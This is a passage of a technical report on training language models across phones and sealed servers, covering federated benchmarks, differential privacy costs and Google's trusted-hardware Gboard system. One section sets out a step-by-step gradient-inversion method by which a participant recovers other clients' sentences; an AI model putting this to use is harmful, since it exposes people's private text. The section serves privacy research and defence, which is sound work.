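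*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these models with published benchmark results, which has 72 billion parameters. Volunteers, who could join or leave freely, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, each participant took 30 local steps and then sent less than 1% as much data as a full update contains. The table compares the model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two centralised models of similar size.

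| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun reference) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Training tokens (trillion) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

This shows that the method scales, but not how much distributing the training reduces model quality. The three models used different training data and recipes, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and better training data since then could hide a considerable loss of quality.

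*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that difference with a model called Pluralis-8B. The model's layers were divided into seven stages and each participant held only one, so activations and gradients crossed the internet at every step. A comparison run on a reliable cluster covered 27,000 of the main run's 60,000 steps and had a slightly lower loss. Both runs used the same compressed design and sparse averaging, so the small gap reflects only the unreliable participants and leaves out any increase in loss from the compression itself.

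| Model | Parameters (billion) | Participants | Hardware per participant | Local steps between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowerLLM | 1.3 | 8 | Servers with A40, A100 or H100 GPUs | 500 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 2–9 | 8 | A group of TPU chips | 24 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | About 20 | At least eight B200 GPUs | 30 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | 330 in total, about 60 at a time | One GPU with at least 24 GB, plus 80 GB of RAM | 20, for 5% of the parameters |

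The participant count for Covenant-72B comes from Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). For Pluralis-8B, the table leaves out the operator's own machines, which ran the first and last stages and part of every stage between them. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger run, still at an early stage, that is training a 100-billion-parameter model on single A100 GPUs around the world. It runs at about 65% of data-centre speed, but that figure doesn't show how well the model is learning.

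Participants in these runs contributed computing power, but the training text came from prepared corpora. In the Covenant run, for example, participants downloaded assigned pieces of a public web dataset. The runs therefore answer part of the first question, about how much performance is lost by averaging rarely, but they don't measure the value of private data. They also avoid the hardest form of client drift, because pieces of one shuffled corpus are much more alike than different people's messages.

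### Fine-tuning on separate datasets

Fine-tuning studies are closer to what phones could do, and some also measure how well clients do when they train only on their own data. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), Sherpa.ai fine-tuned nine models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on medical exam questions, and seven of them on financial sentiment. It divided each dataset among five simulated institutions. Federated training ran for four rounds, with one pass over the local data in each. The centralised and single-institution models also made four passes over their data.

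The table gives the average accuracy over all models with LoRA adapters, calculated from Sherpa.ai's individual results.

| Dataset | Each institution alone (%) | Federated (%) | Centralised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.3 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| FPB (financial news) | 63.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| FiQA-SA (financial posts and headlines) | 69.9 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

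Federated training came within about two points of centralised training on all four datasets. Storing the base model in quantised form, as a phone would, made little difference to the gap. With the quantised model, federated training averaged 61.0% on MedQA and centralised training averaged 62.1%.

A few losses were larger than the averages suggest. One medical model reached 64.6% on MedMCQA with centralised training and only 52.7% with federated training. The same model with quantised weights lost only 2.5 points, so the bad result may be a failed run. Sherpa.ai used a single random seed throughout, so such cases are hard to interpret and differences of a point or two are weak evidence. The company also sells the federated platform it used for the tests.

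Federated training's large advantage over training alone partly comes from how Sherpa.ai divided the data. It gave each institution a different mix of answer letters, so one might have unusually many medical questions with the answer A and another unusually many with the answer C. A model trained at a single institution can learn to favour the letter that is common there and then fail on a balanced test. Real hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping, which have nothing to do with the letter of the right answer.

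Another of Sherpa.ai's results supports this explanation. IA3 is a smaller adapter that only rescales some of the model's activations. On FiQA-SA, all seven models scored lower with IA3 than with LoRA in centralised training, but five scored higher with IA3 when institutions trained alone. One 4-billion-parameter model trained alone scored 85.4% with IA3 and 65.5% with LoRA, probably because the smaller adapter couldn't fit the skewed answers as closely. With IA3, federated training raised that model's score by only half a point.

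Other benchmarks try to make the clients more realistic. Sherpa.ai describes FedLLM-Bench as one of the first to do so for language models, with diverse clients and tests of both instruction tuning and training on human preferences. FlowerTune is a public leaderboard that covers general language tasks, finance, medicine and programming. Instruction tuning is closer to what a phone assistant does than answering multiple-choice questions is, but its results are harder to score. In the chat test by Wang and colleagues, stacked adapters came close to centralised training, but plain averaging fell well short.

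Sherpa.ai doesn't report how the models did before fine-tuning, so its results can't show what the private data added. The clearest evidence on this comes from the personalisation tests by Geyko and colleagues, where a shared adapter trained on pooled data nearly doubled film-tagging accuracy. That gain is roughly the most that federated training could achieve. It will also depend on the base model, because a model that already does a task well has less to learn from users, and base models keep improving.

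### What carries over to phones

The large runs show that billion-parameter models can learn well when their copies train separately for tens of steps and are then averaged, even if some participants come and go. This method does not depend on having a data centre. Whether it would work was still an open question when Google trained its first keyboard models.

Other parts of the recipes do depend on large, long-lived participants. A member of the Covenant run processed about 12 million tokens per round, roughly 600 times the 20,000 that a phone might manage in a few minutes. It sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update and kept the rest for later rounds. A phone that takes part once would never send the rest. The Covenant system also tests individual updates and leaves out bad ones, but secure aggregation is designed to prevent the server from seeing individual updates.

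Participants could join and leave the Pluralis-8B training run, but few phones would meet its conditions. A new participant received averaged parameters for 500 steps, or about seven hours at the run's usual speed, before it contributed to the average. The system removed newcomers that failed in two of any three consecutive averaging rounds. In smaller tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training suffered when less than about 85% of the participants took part in averaging.

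Federated averaging on phones is less affected by dropouts. Every round starts from the server's copy of the model, so a phone that drops out leaves no outdated model behind and doesn't make the remaining phones' models drift further apart.

The small size of each person's dataset limits how far a phone can drift in one round. With 20,000 tokens, it can take only about 80 steps on texts of 250 tokens, or 10 steps if it combines eight texts in each. But a person's messages are also a small and peculiar sample of language, so the phone may take most of its steps in directions that don't help anyone else. Averaging a thousand phones cancels much of this randomness, but not the bias in the two-client example, which would remain with a thousand clients of each kind.

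It seems plausible that federated training of adapters on phones would come within a few points of centralised training, but the evidence is indirect. The fine-tuning tests used five or ten clients, and in Sherpa.ai's tests every client took part in every round. Qin and colleagues used hundreds of clients but simulated them. The good results for full pre-training on servers have little bearing on phones yet, because a phone doesn't have enough memory for a single training step.

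None of these studies trained a billion-parameter model across phones belonging to many people. The 2018 keyboard training used real phones but a tiny model. Geyko and colleagues trained adapters on a phone that were about as good as those trained on a server, but each adapter served one user. The 2024 announcement *Introducing FlowerLLM*, by Lane, Sani and Iacob, listed pre-training on networks of smartphones as a longer-term goal that would "require further breakthroughs".

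A direct test would compare the same adapter trained across several thousand people's phones, on a server with those people's text, and on a server with only public text. For the second run, participants would have to agree to hand over the text that federated learning is meant to keep on their phones.

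## What differential privacy costs as models grow

A phone's update can reveal some of its owner's text, and so can the finished model. Differential privacy limits both leaks by adding random noise during training. Google's keyboard models, which have a few million parameters, still work well enough to use with this noise. For larger models, the loss of quality depends on how many parameters are trained, how many people take part, and whether training starts from scratch.

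### Recovering text from updates and models

The word embedding table is the simplest example of how an update leaks what a user typed. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, the gradient of the input table is zero in every row whose word does not occur in the text, so anyone who sees one phone's update can list the words its owner typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words with high accuracy, along with most of their order. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack.

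Secure aggregation hides single updates from the server, but their average can leak as well. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed how one participant can read other participants' sentences. Every client receives the model before and after a round, and the difference gives the average update. The attacker subtracts its own contribution and then works in a loop:

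1. It lists the words that occur in the other clients' text.
2. It builds candidate sentences from them, word by word, and keeps those that read fluently and fit the gradient of the output layer.
3. For each candidate, it computes the gradient that the sentence would have produced and checks whether the average contains it.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and starts again.

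In one test, four clients trained a 160-million-parameter model on 32 short film-review sentences each. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and seven more passes brought the total to 100. Limiting gradient size made no difference, but every level of added noise tested reduced the recoveries to zero.

A large cohort of phones is much harder to attack. Recovery drops towards zero when a round contains many more tokens than the model's width, the length of its internal vectors. Above that width, the best results recovered up to 80.2% of sentences, in rounds with at most four times as many tokens as the width. A thousand phones with 20,000 tokens each would contribute about 10,000 times as many tokens as the width of a typical 3-billion-parameter model. The attack also works fully on only one family of Transformers, and the tests used full fine-tuning instead of adapters.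 The attack is weak evidence that phone cohorts leak today, but it shows that averaging alone does not guarantee privacy. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) also argues that researchers have underestimated such attacks on language models.

Finished models leak training data because they memorise some of it. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a test in which Google gave its Gemma models 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether they continued with the next 50. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages exactly or almost exactly. The VaultGemma model, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start, reproduced none. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes how a model can also reveal whether a particular person's text was in its training data,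 even without quoting it.

### What the guarantee means

Differential privacy compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one lacks some of the data. A randomised training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

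With $\varepsilon = 1$, the extra data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, call a guarantee near 1 strong and one near 10 reasonable. These factors are worst-case bounds, and Xu and Zhang point to tests in which models seemed more private than their bounds imply.

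The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much the two datasets differ. In example-level privacy they differ by one text, and in user-level privacy they differ by everything one person contributed. Someone who mentions an illness in fifty messages gets little protection from example-level privacy, because hiding any one message leaves the other forty-nine. Training on phones needs user-level privacy, which Google uses for Gboard.

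The guarantee also covers anything later computed from the model without going back to the data, which is what makes private synthetic text possible.

Google often states its guarantees as zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, with a single number, $\rho$. The definition requires that for every $\alpha > 1$,

$$D_\alpha\big(\mathcal{A}(D)\,\|\,\mathcal{A}(D')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha$$

where $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its practical advantage is that the values of $\rho$ for successive rounds simply add up. A standard formula converts the total:

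$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Google's first keyboard model with a formal guarantee had $\rho = 0.81$. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$ the formula gives $\varepsilon = 9.4$, and Google's tighter calculation gives 8.9.

### Clipping and noise

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, added user-level privacy to federated averaging by changing two steps. If a phone's update $\Delta_k$ is longer than a fixed limit $C$, the phone scales it down to length $C$, a step called clipping. The server then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter in the sum of the updates. With $B$ phones of equal weight, the average becomes

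$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{k} \Delta_k \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping ensures that one person can shift the sum by at most $C$, however unusual their text, so noise proportional to $C$ can hide anyone's contribution. Each round a person joins adds $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ to their privacy loss, or 0.02 when $\sigma = 5$. Setting $C$ too low distorts many updates, while setting it too high adds more noise than necessary, so Xu and colleagues let the system adjust $C$ during training based on how long the updates are.

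With enough users, McMahan and colleagues found almost no loss in accuracy. The price was more computation, because each round needed more clients.

This method requires trusting the server to add the noise. Phones can add noise before secure aggregation, but Daly and colleagues report that in Google's system this noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

Private training in a data centre also needs less noise for the same guarantee, because the server picks each batch at random and an attacker cannot tell whether a given person's data was in it. A federated server can't sample at random because it has to take whichever phones are idle and charging. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced DP-FTRL, an algorithm that needs no random sampling.

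DP-FTRL makes the noise in different rounds partly cancel out. The model after $t$ rounds depends on the running total of all updates. With independent noise, the total after 2,000 rounds has $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ times the noise of one round. The original DP-FTRL groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 1,024, and adds noise once to each block's total. Any running total up to round 2,000 is the sum of at most 11 blocks, and each update belongs to at most 11. If every phone takes part once, the same privacy requires $\sqrt{11}$ times as much noise per block, and adding 11 blocks multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{11}$ again. The running total then has at most 11 times the noise of one round, instead of 45.

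Later versions replace the blocks with better correlation patterns. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) proves that such noise has an advantage and also applies it to client updates that combine several local steps, as in federated averaging.

### Google's keyboard models

By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 Gboard language models with user-level differential privacy guarantees, in at least seven languages and 15 countries. According to Xu and Zhang, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, equivalent to a zCDP $\rho$ of 0.0144 to 1.86. In tests with users, the models did about as well as earlier ones trained without differential privacy, or clearly better than the non-neural models they replaced.

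All of these models were first trained on public web text. The engineers then used simulations on public data to find the most noise, relative to the average update, that still gave a useful model. They increased the cohort while keeping that ratio fixed. Averaging over a larger cohort shrinks the noise, so the server can add more of it to the sum and give each person stronger protection.

This recipe needs a lot of people. The Portuguese model for Brazil reached $\varepsilon = 0.994$ with more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone could take part more than twice. That makes 24 million contributions from at least 12 million phones, in 14 days. Spain has fewer users, and its model went from $\varepsilon = 8.9$ to 5.37 and then 3.42. The last improvement came only from a better version of DP-FTRL, with the same number of phones per round. (Google lowered its privacy budgets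 further in 2026, after moving training to sealed server hardware.)

### How the noise grows with the model

After the server divides by $B$, each of the $d$ trained parameters carries noise with standard deviation $\sigma C/B$. The noise as a whole then has a length of about

$$\frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{B}$$

The average of the clipped updates can't be longer than $C$, and it is usually much shorter because people's updates point in different directions. The table gives the length of the noise for $\sigma = 5$, which is only an illustration because Xu and Zhang don't report the value Google used.

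| Trained parameters | 6,500 phones | 12,000 phones | 100,000 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 million (largest keyboard model) | 1.9C | 1.1C | 0.13C |
| 15 million (adapter for a 3-billion model) | 3.0C | 1.6C | 0.19C |
| 3 billion (the whole model) | 42C | 23C | 2.7C |

In full training, the noise is 42 times as long as the longest possible signal, but length is a poor guide to harm because the noise spreads evenly over millions of directions. In any single direction it is only $\sigma C/B$, or 0.0008C with 6,500 phones. If the average update has a length of 0.1C, it is 130 times as strong as the noise in its own direction. The updates also keep pushing the same way from round to round, while the noise changes direction at random. Google's keyboard model trains well, although judging by length it should be in trouble too if its $\sigma$ was anywhere near 5.

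The noise in all the other directions still moves the model about at random. With a server learning rate of 1, one round of it raises the loss on average by roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma C}{B}\right)^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$. If the loss curved equally in all directions, the harm would grow in proportion to $d$. In fine-tuning, though, extra parameters probably add little to the sum. As in Malladi and colleagues' argument about forward-only training, the loss is nearly flat in most directions, and the gradients seem to lie mostly in the few others.

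Results from fine-tuning fit this explanation, though they don't test it directly. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) trained small sets of parameters in four sizes of GPT-2 to turn data into sentences, with $\varepsilon = 6.8$ for each example. Scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, rose with model size, from 38.5 to 42.0, 43.1 and 43.8. A model trained without privacy scored 48.1. If the harm grew as fast as the length of the noise, the largest model should have scored lowest. But Ganesh and Charles (2025) write in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that the extra noise for user-level privacy becomes a bigger problem as models grow.

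Adapters avoid much of the uncertainty. Training 15 million parameters instead of 3 billion makes the noise vector 14 times shorter. Full training would need 14 times as many phones per round, or about 92,000, to achieve the same reduction. If each phone took part at most twice in 2,000 rounds, that would require 92 million phones.

### Pre-training with privacy

All the large-model results below come from training on servers with the data in one place. They show the drawbacks of adding noise, but not the further difficulties of training on phones.

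Pre-training starts from random values, so the argument about flat directions applies much less to it. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models of 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They then calculated which combination of model size, batch size and training length works best for a given amount of computation, number of people and $\varepsilon$.

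The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With $10^{22}$ operations, it has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy. For $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10, it should be trained on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, rather than the usual 20. Beyond some point, more computation barely lowers the loss. With 100 million people and $\varepsilon = 1$, that point is $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million parameters.

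To train a 1-billion-parameter model well, McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, $\varepsilon \approx 10$ and $10^{23}$ operations. That is about 90 times the arithmetic of ordinary pre-training for a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens. The figures are extrapolations, and the experiments used one fairly small batch size, so they may understate the benefit of larger batches. The analysis assumes that each person contributes a single sequence of 512 tokens, so protecting a sequence is the same as protecting a person. If people contribute more, the relevant count is still the number of people.

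Google applied these scaling laws in VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model from September 2025. Its privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ at $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Google trained it on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 53 trillion tokens counting repeats. Because the batch was so large and $\sigma$ was only 0.61, the noise was about 0.04C long.

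A phone cohort could not do the same, even with half a million phones per round. The small $\sigma$ was enough only because the server drew its batches at random from a very large corpus. Without random sampling, a single contribution at that noise level would already give $\varepsilon \approx 12$ by the conversion formula above.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. Scores are percentages.

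| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says that private training today produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. VaultGemma probably trails Gemma 3 partly because it used the data and architecture of the older Gemma 2.

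*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which these models wrote encyclopedia articles and another language model checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's training data, reached 50.3%. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when it was trained.

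VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If the same passage occurs twice in the corpus, each copy counts separately. This is workable for web text, where nobody knows which pages belong to whom, but it would be far too weak for phones. Someone who contributes 20,000 tokens fills about 20 sequences. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule that multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of sequences and increases $\delta$ exponentially. By this rule, VaultGemma's $\delta$ for 20 sequences would exceed 1, which guarantees nothing. Tighter calculations could improve on this, but with trade-offs.

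### Fine-tuning with privacy

Chua and colleagues measured how much model quality falls when differential privacy protects all of a user's data together. They trained LoRA adapters for the smallest GPT-2 on up to ten emails from each of about 18,000 senders at the company Enron. Perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$. On summaries of books, where the guarantee covered a whole book, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to between 27.0 and 27.3. The loss on emails is large, but 18,000 people is a small population. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* notes that studies of user-level privacy commonly use around 100,000 users, because quality can drop sharply with fewer.

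Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) used data from more users in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 136 million Stack Overflow posts from 342,477 users, and on news articles from 8,759 websites, each treated as a user. They removed overlapping text from the pre-training data so that earlier training on the same text could not improve the results. In every setting, private fine-tuning gave a lower loss than no fine-tuning.

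To protect a user, the server can sample single examples, limit how many each user supplies, and add enough noise to cover all of them. Alternatively, it can sample whole users and clip each user's average gradient, much as federated averaging does. In a comparison of the two methods, sampling users usually worked better, especially when privacy was strong or computation was plentiful.

Including more users and using fewer examples from each also helped for the same amount of computation. Earlier federated experiments on Stack Overflow used 1,000 users with 256 examples each. Charles and colleagues got a lower loss from 4,096 users with 64 examples each. A phone system would also benefit from shorter local training on more phones, though every extra phone has to download the model.

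The values of $\varepsilon$ in these experiments are optimistic. The calculations assume random sampling, but the program shuffled the data instead, which can give weaker privacy. For the news articles, the calculations also assume ten times as many users as there were. Charles and colleagues warn against using such figures as guarantees for sensitive data.

A lower loss doesn't always mean a more accurate model. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles written after its pre-training data ended. The privacy guarantee covered sequences of 512 tokens. The table shows the share of correct claims in the articles the model wrote after fine-tuning.

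| GPT-J | AI topics (%) | Science topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, GPT-J learned nothing measurable about AI topics, most of which were new to it, although its training loss kept falling. On science topics, the privately trained models often had lower perplexity than the one trained without privacy, but they still generated more false claims. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge.

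Ramesh and colleagues also taught the smallest GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes over the data. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass to be learned, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model learned none. The test used only 30 facts, so these thresholds would not apply directly to a cohort of thousands of phones, where much more data reduces the effect of the noise.

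Newer methods have not closed the gap. In *DP-SelFT*, Wu (2026) describes the loss from private fine-tuning as substantial even with LoRA, and proposes choosing more carefully which parameters to train. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* also reports noticeable losses in federated LoRA, although its privacy guarantee protects only single examples.

How much differential privacy hurts a model trained on phones depends as much on what the model has to learn as on its size. A shared adapter could probably learn phrasing and new slang that many thousands of people use. It would have much more trouble learning facts that only a few people mention, which differential privacy is meant to hide when they are personal.

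## Moving the training from phones to sealed server hardware

Most obstacles to training a billion-parameter model across phones come from the phones themselves. Servers don't have these problems, but whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything on it. Google's newest federated system sends people's text to servers whose hardware should stop even Google from reading it. Daly and colleagues announced the system on 2 October 2026, and Google already uses it to train models for Gboard.

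### How sealed hardware works

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a zone inside a server that the rest of the machine can't read. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the server's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several users) and the company's own administrators should have no access to the data in it. The processor encrypts the zone's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Google's system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which can each seal off a whole virtual machine.

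Encrypted memory would be of little use if the operator could load a program that copied everything out again. A TEE therefore also has to prove which program it is running, through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. When the sealed machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its software. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes.
2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
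3. A distant computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it trusts.
4. If both are correct, it sends data in a form that only this sealed machine can decrypt.

Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that sealed hardware separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. A phone's owner no longer has to trust the cloud provider's promises, but does have to trust AMD or Intel. Cryptographers can compute directly on encrypted data without special hardware, but de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, in *AI Assistants*, consider these methods still too computationally demanding for AI.

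Apple, Google and Meta use sealed servers to run language models that are too large for a phone. Meta's PAPAYA system used them for federated training as early as 2021, but only to add up the updates. The phones still computed the gradients, so the limits on model size remained.

### One upload per phone

Google first used its framework for statistics. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Gboard finds new words that people type, and Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, apply the same approach to AI features on phones. The version for training, which Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, can run any Python program. It works like this:

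1. A developer writes the training program. An access policy contains its full text, along with the hashes of the server software that may run it, and Google publishes the policy in a public log.
2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a cluster of TEEs. The phone checks that the log lists both the key service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. It has nothing more to do.
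4. Once enough uploads have arrived, the operator starts the program in a TEE called the root. The key service compares the root's firmware, kernel, operating system and program container with the policy, and releases the decryption keys only if they all match.
5. The root divides the work among other TEEs, after checking the attestation of each one.
6. The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only noised versions of it.

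The policy fixes in advance which programs may read the data, so a developer who later thinks of a new use has to collect new uploads. The keys also expire after a set time, although the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

With the older system, an expert could have inspected a phone's software to see whether it used secure aggregation, but nobody outside Google could check what the server did, including whether it added the noise. Now the code that adds the noise is public. In one example policy, the program stops with an error if its total privacy loss would exceed a zCDP of 0.58, whatever settings the operator supplies.

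A crash could weaken privacy if the server then repeated a round and released its result a second time with fresh random noise, because an observer could average the two results and remove some of the noise. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and saves an encrypted recovery point after each round. If it fails in round 206, it can resume from the recovery point saved after any round from 200 to 205. The system blocks earlier recovery points because the program would then release round 200's model again.

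The phone then does very little work. Twenty thousand tokens of English take up roughly 90 KB, compared with 30 MB for an adapter update. The phone also doesn't need the base model or the memory to train it, so nearly any phone could contribute to a model of any size.

The server could also avoid client drift, because machines in one data centre can average after every step.

### What Google measured

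The first comparison measured how many phones take part. In both systems, a phone counted as available if it was charging, was on Wi-Fi and had enough battery. The old system trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished one. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

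The old system had too few places to include everyone, with 19.5 million across 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones, and it filled them unevenly. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, and those that contributed did so 2.3 times on average. The new system had the same number of places and used each upload only once or twice. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data, and very few failed because of an interruption.

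Collecting all the uploads first also improves privacy. A person's privacy loss depends on how many rounds use their data and on how far apart those rounds are. In the old system, a phone could return after six days, and the server had little control over how many rounds had passed by then. The new system can work through all the uploads in order before reusing any. For an English model, Google had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so one pass took about 1,800 rounds.

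| English model after 5,000 rounds | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets how much noise the server adds. The new system needs 46% less noise for the same privacy guarantee. The old system would have needed more than 12,000 phones per round to get averages with as little noise.

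The figure of 9.54 is calculated, while the old system's real run used a multiplier of 7.38. Because zCDP privacy loss is inversely proportional to the square of the multiplier, that run had a loss of about 0.39 after 5,000 rounds. The new schedule would have reduced it to about 0.11 with the same noise.

Google then tested English models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model from the new system had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model after an adjustment for its different noise method. Neither typing speed nor the share of words that users corrected changed measurably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

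Cutting the zCDP privacy budget to a third lowers the more familiar $\varepsilon$ by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ under the standard conversion. This is still a large improvement, because the most that one person's data can multiply the probability of any result falls from about 4,000 to about 100.

In this live test, privacy improved and quality stayed level, although the paper's abstract also says that the new system makes Gboard models more accurate. Google tried only one combination of cohort size and number of rounds per model, so better settings may exist. Daly and colleagues calculate that the required noise jumps whenever a longer run forces the server to use each upload one more time, so it makes sense to end a run just before such a jump.

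Hiding from the operator which uploads each round uses would allow a stronger privacy guarantee without more noise, a further gain that would matter more for large models. The operator can't read the uploads, but it can see which ones are used. The privacy calculation therefore can't include the benefit of random sampling, which let Google train VaultGemma with very little noise. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding the selection by shuffling the uploads verifiably, or by fetching more of them in each round than the program uses.

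### Ten million parameters so far

Although the new system no longer trains on phones, none of these tests involved a large model. The biggest model Google has trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, which is at the lower end of the range that Google's engineers gave in 2024 for training on phones.

According to Daly and colleagues, much larger models may require GPUs in the sealed machines and faster communication between the root and the others. The experiments used as few as 14 machines. A rough calculation shows why that would not be enough for a 3-billion-parameter model. Training an adapter takes about 12 billion operations per token if the server has enough memory to skip checkpointing. With 6,500 people per round and 20,000 tokens from each, one round takes

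$$6{,}500 \times 20{,}000 \times 12 \times 10^9 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

If 14 servers without GPUs each sustained 3 trillion operations per second, a round would take about 10 hours, and 2,000 rounds would take more than two years. The decryption keys would expire long before training finished, since in one of Google's examples they last 30 days, which has to cover both collection and training. A hundred GPUs running at 400 trillion operations per second each could finish all 2,000 rounds in less than a day.

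Memory would not be an obstacle, since one large accelerator can hold the 48 GB needed to fully train such a model, not counting activations. The servers could do full fine-tuning as well as adapter training, though full fine-tuning would require them to exchange updates of several gigabytes.

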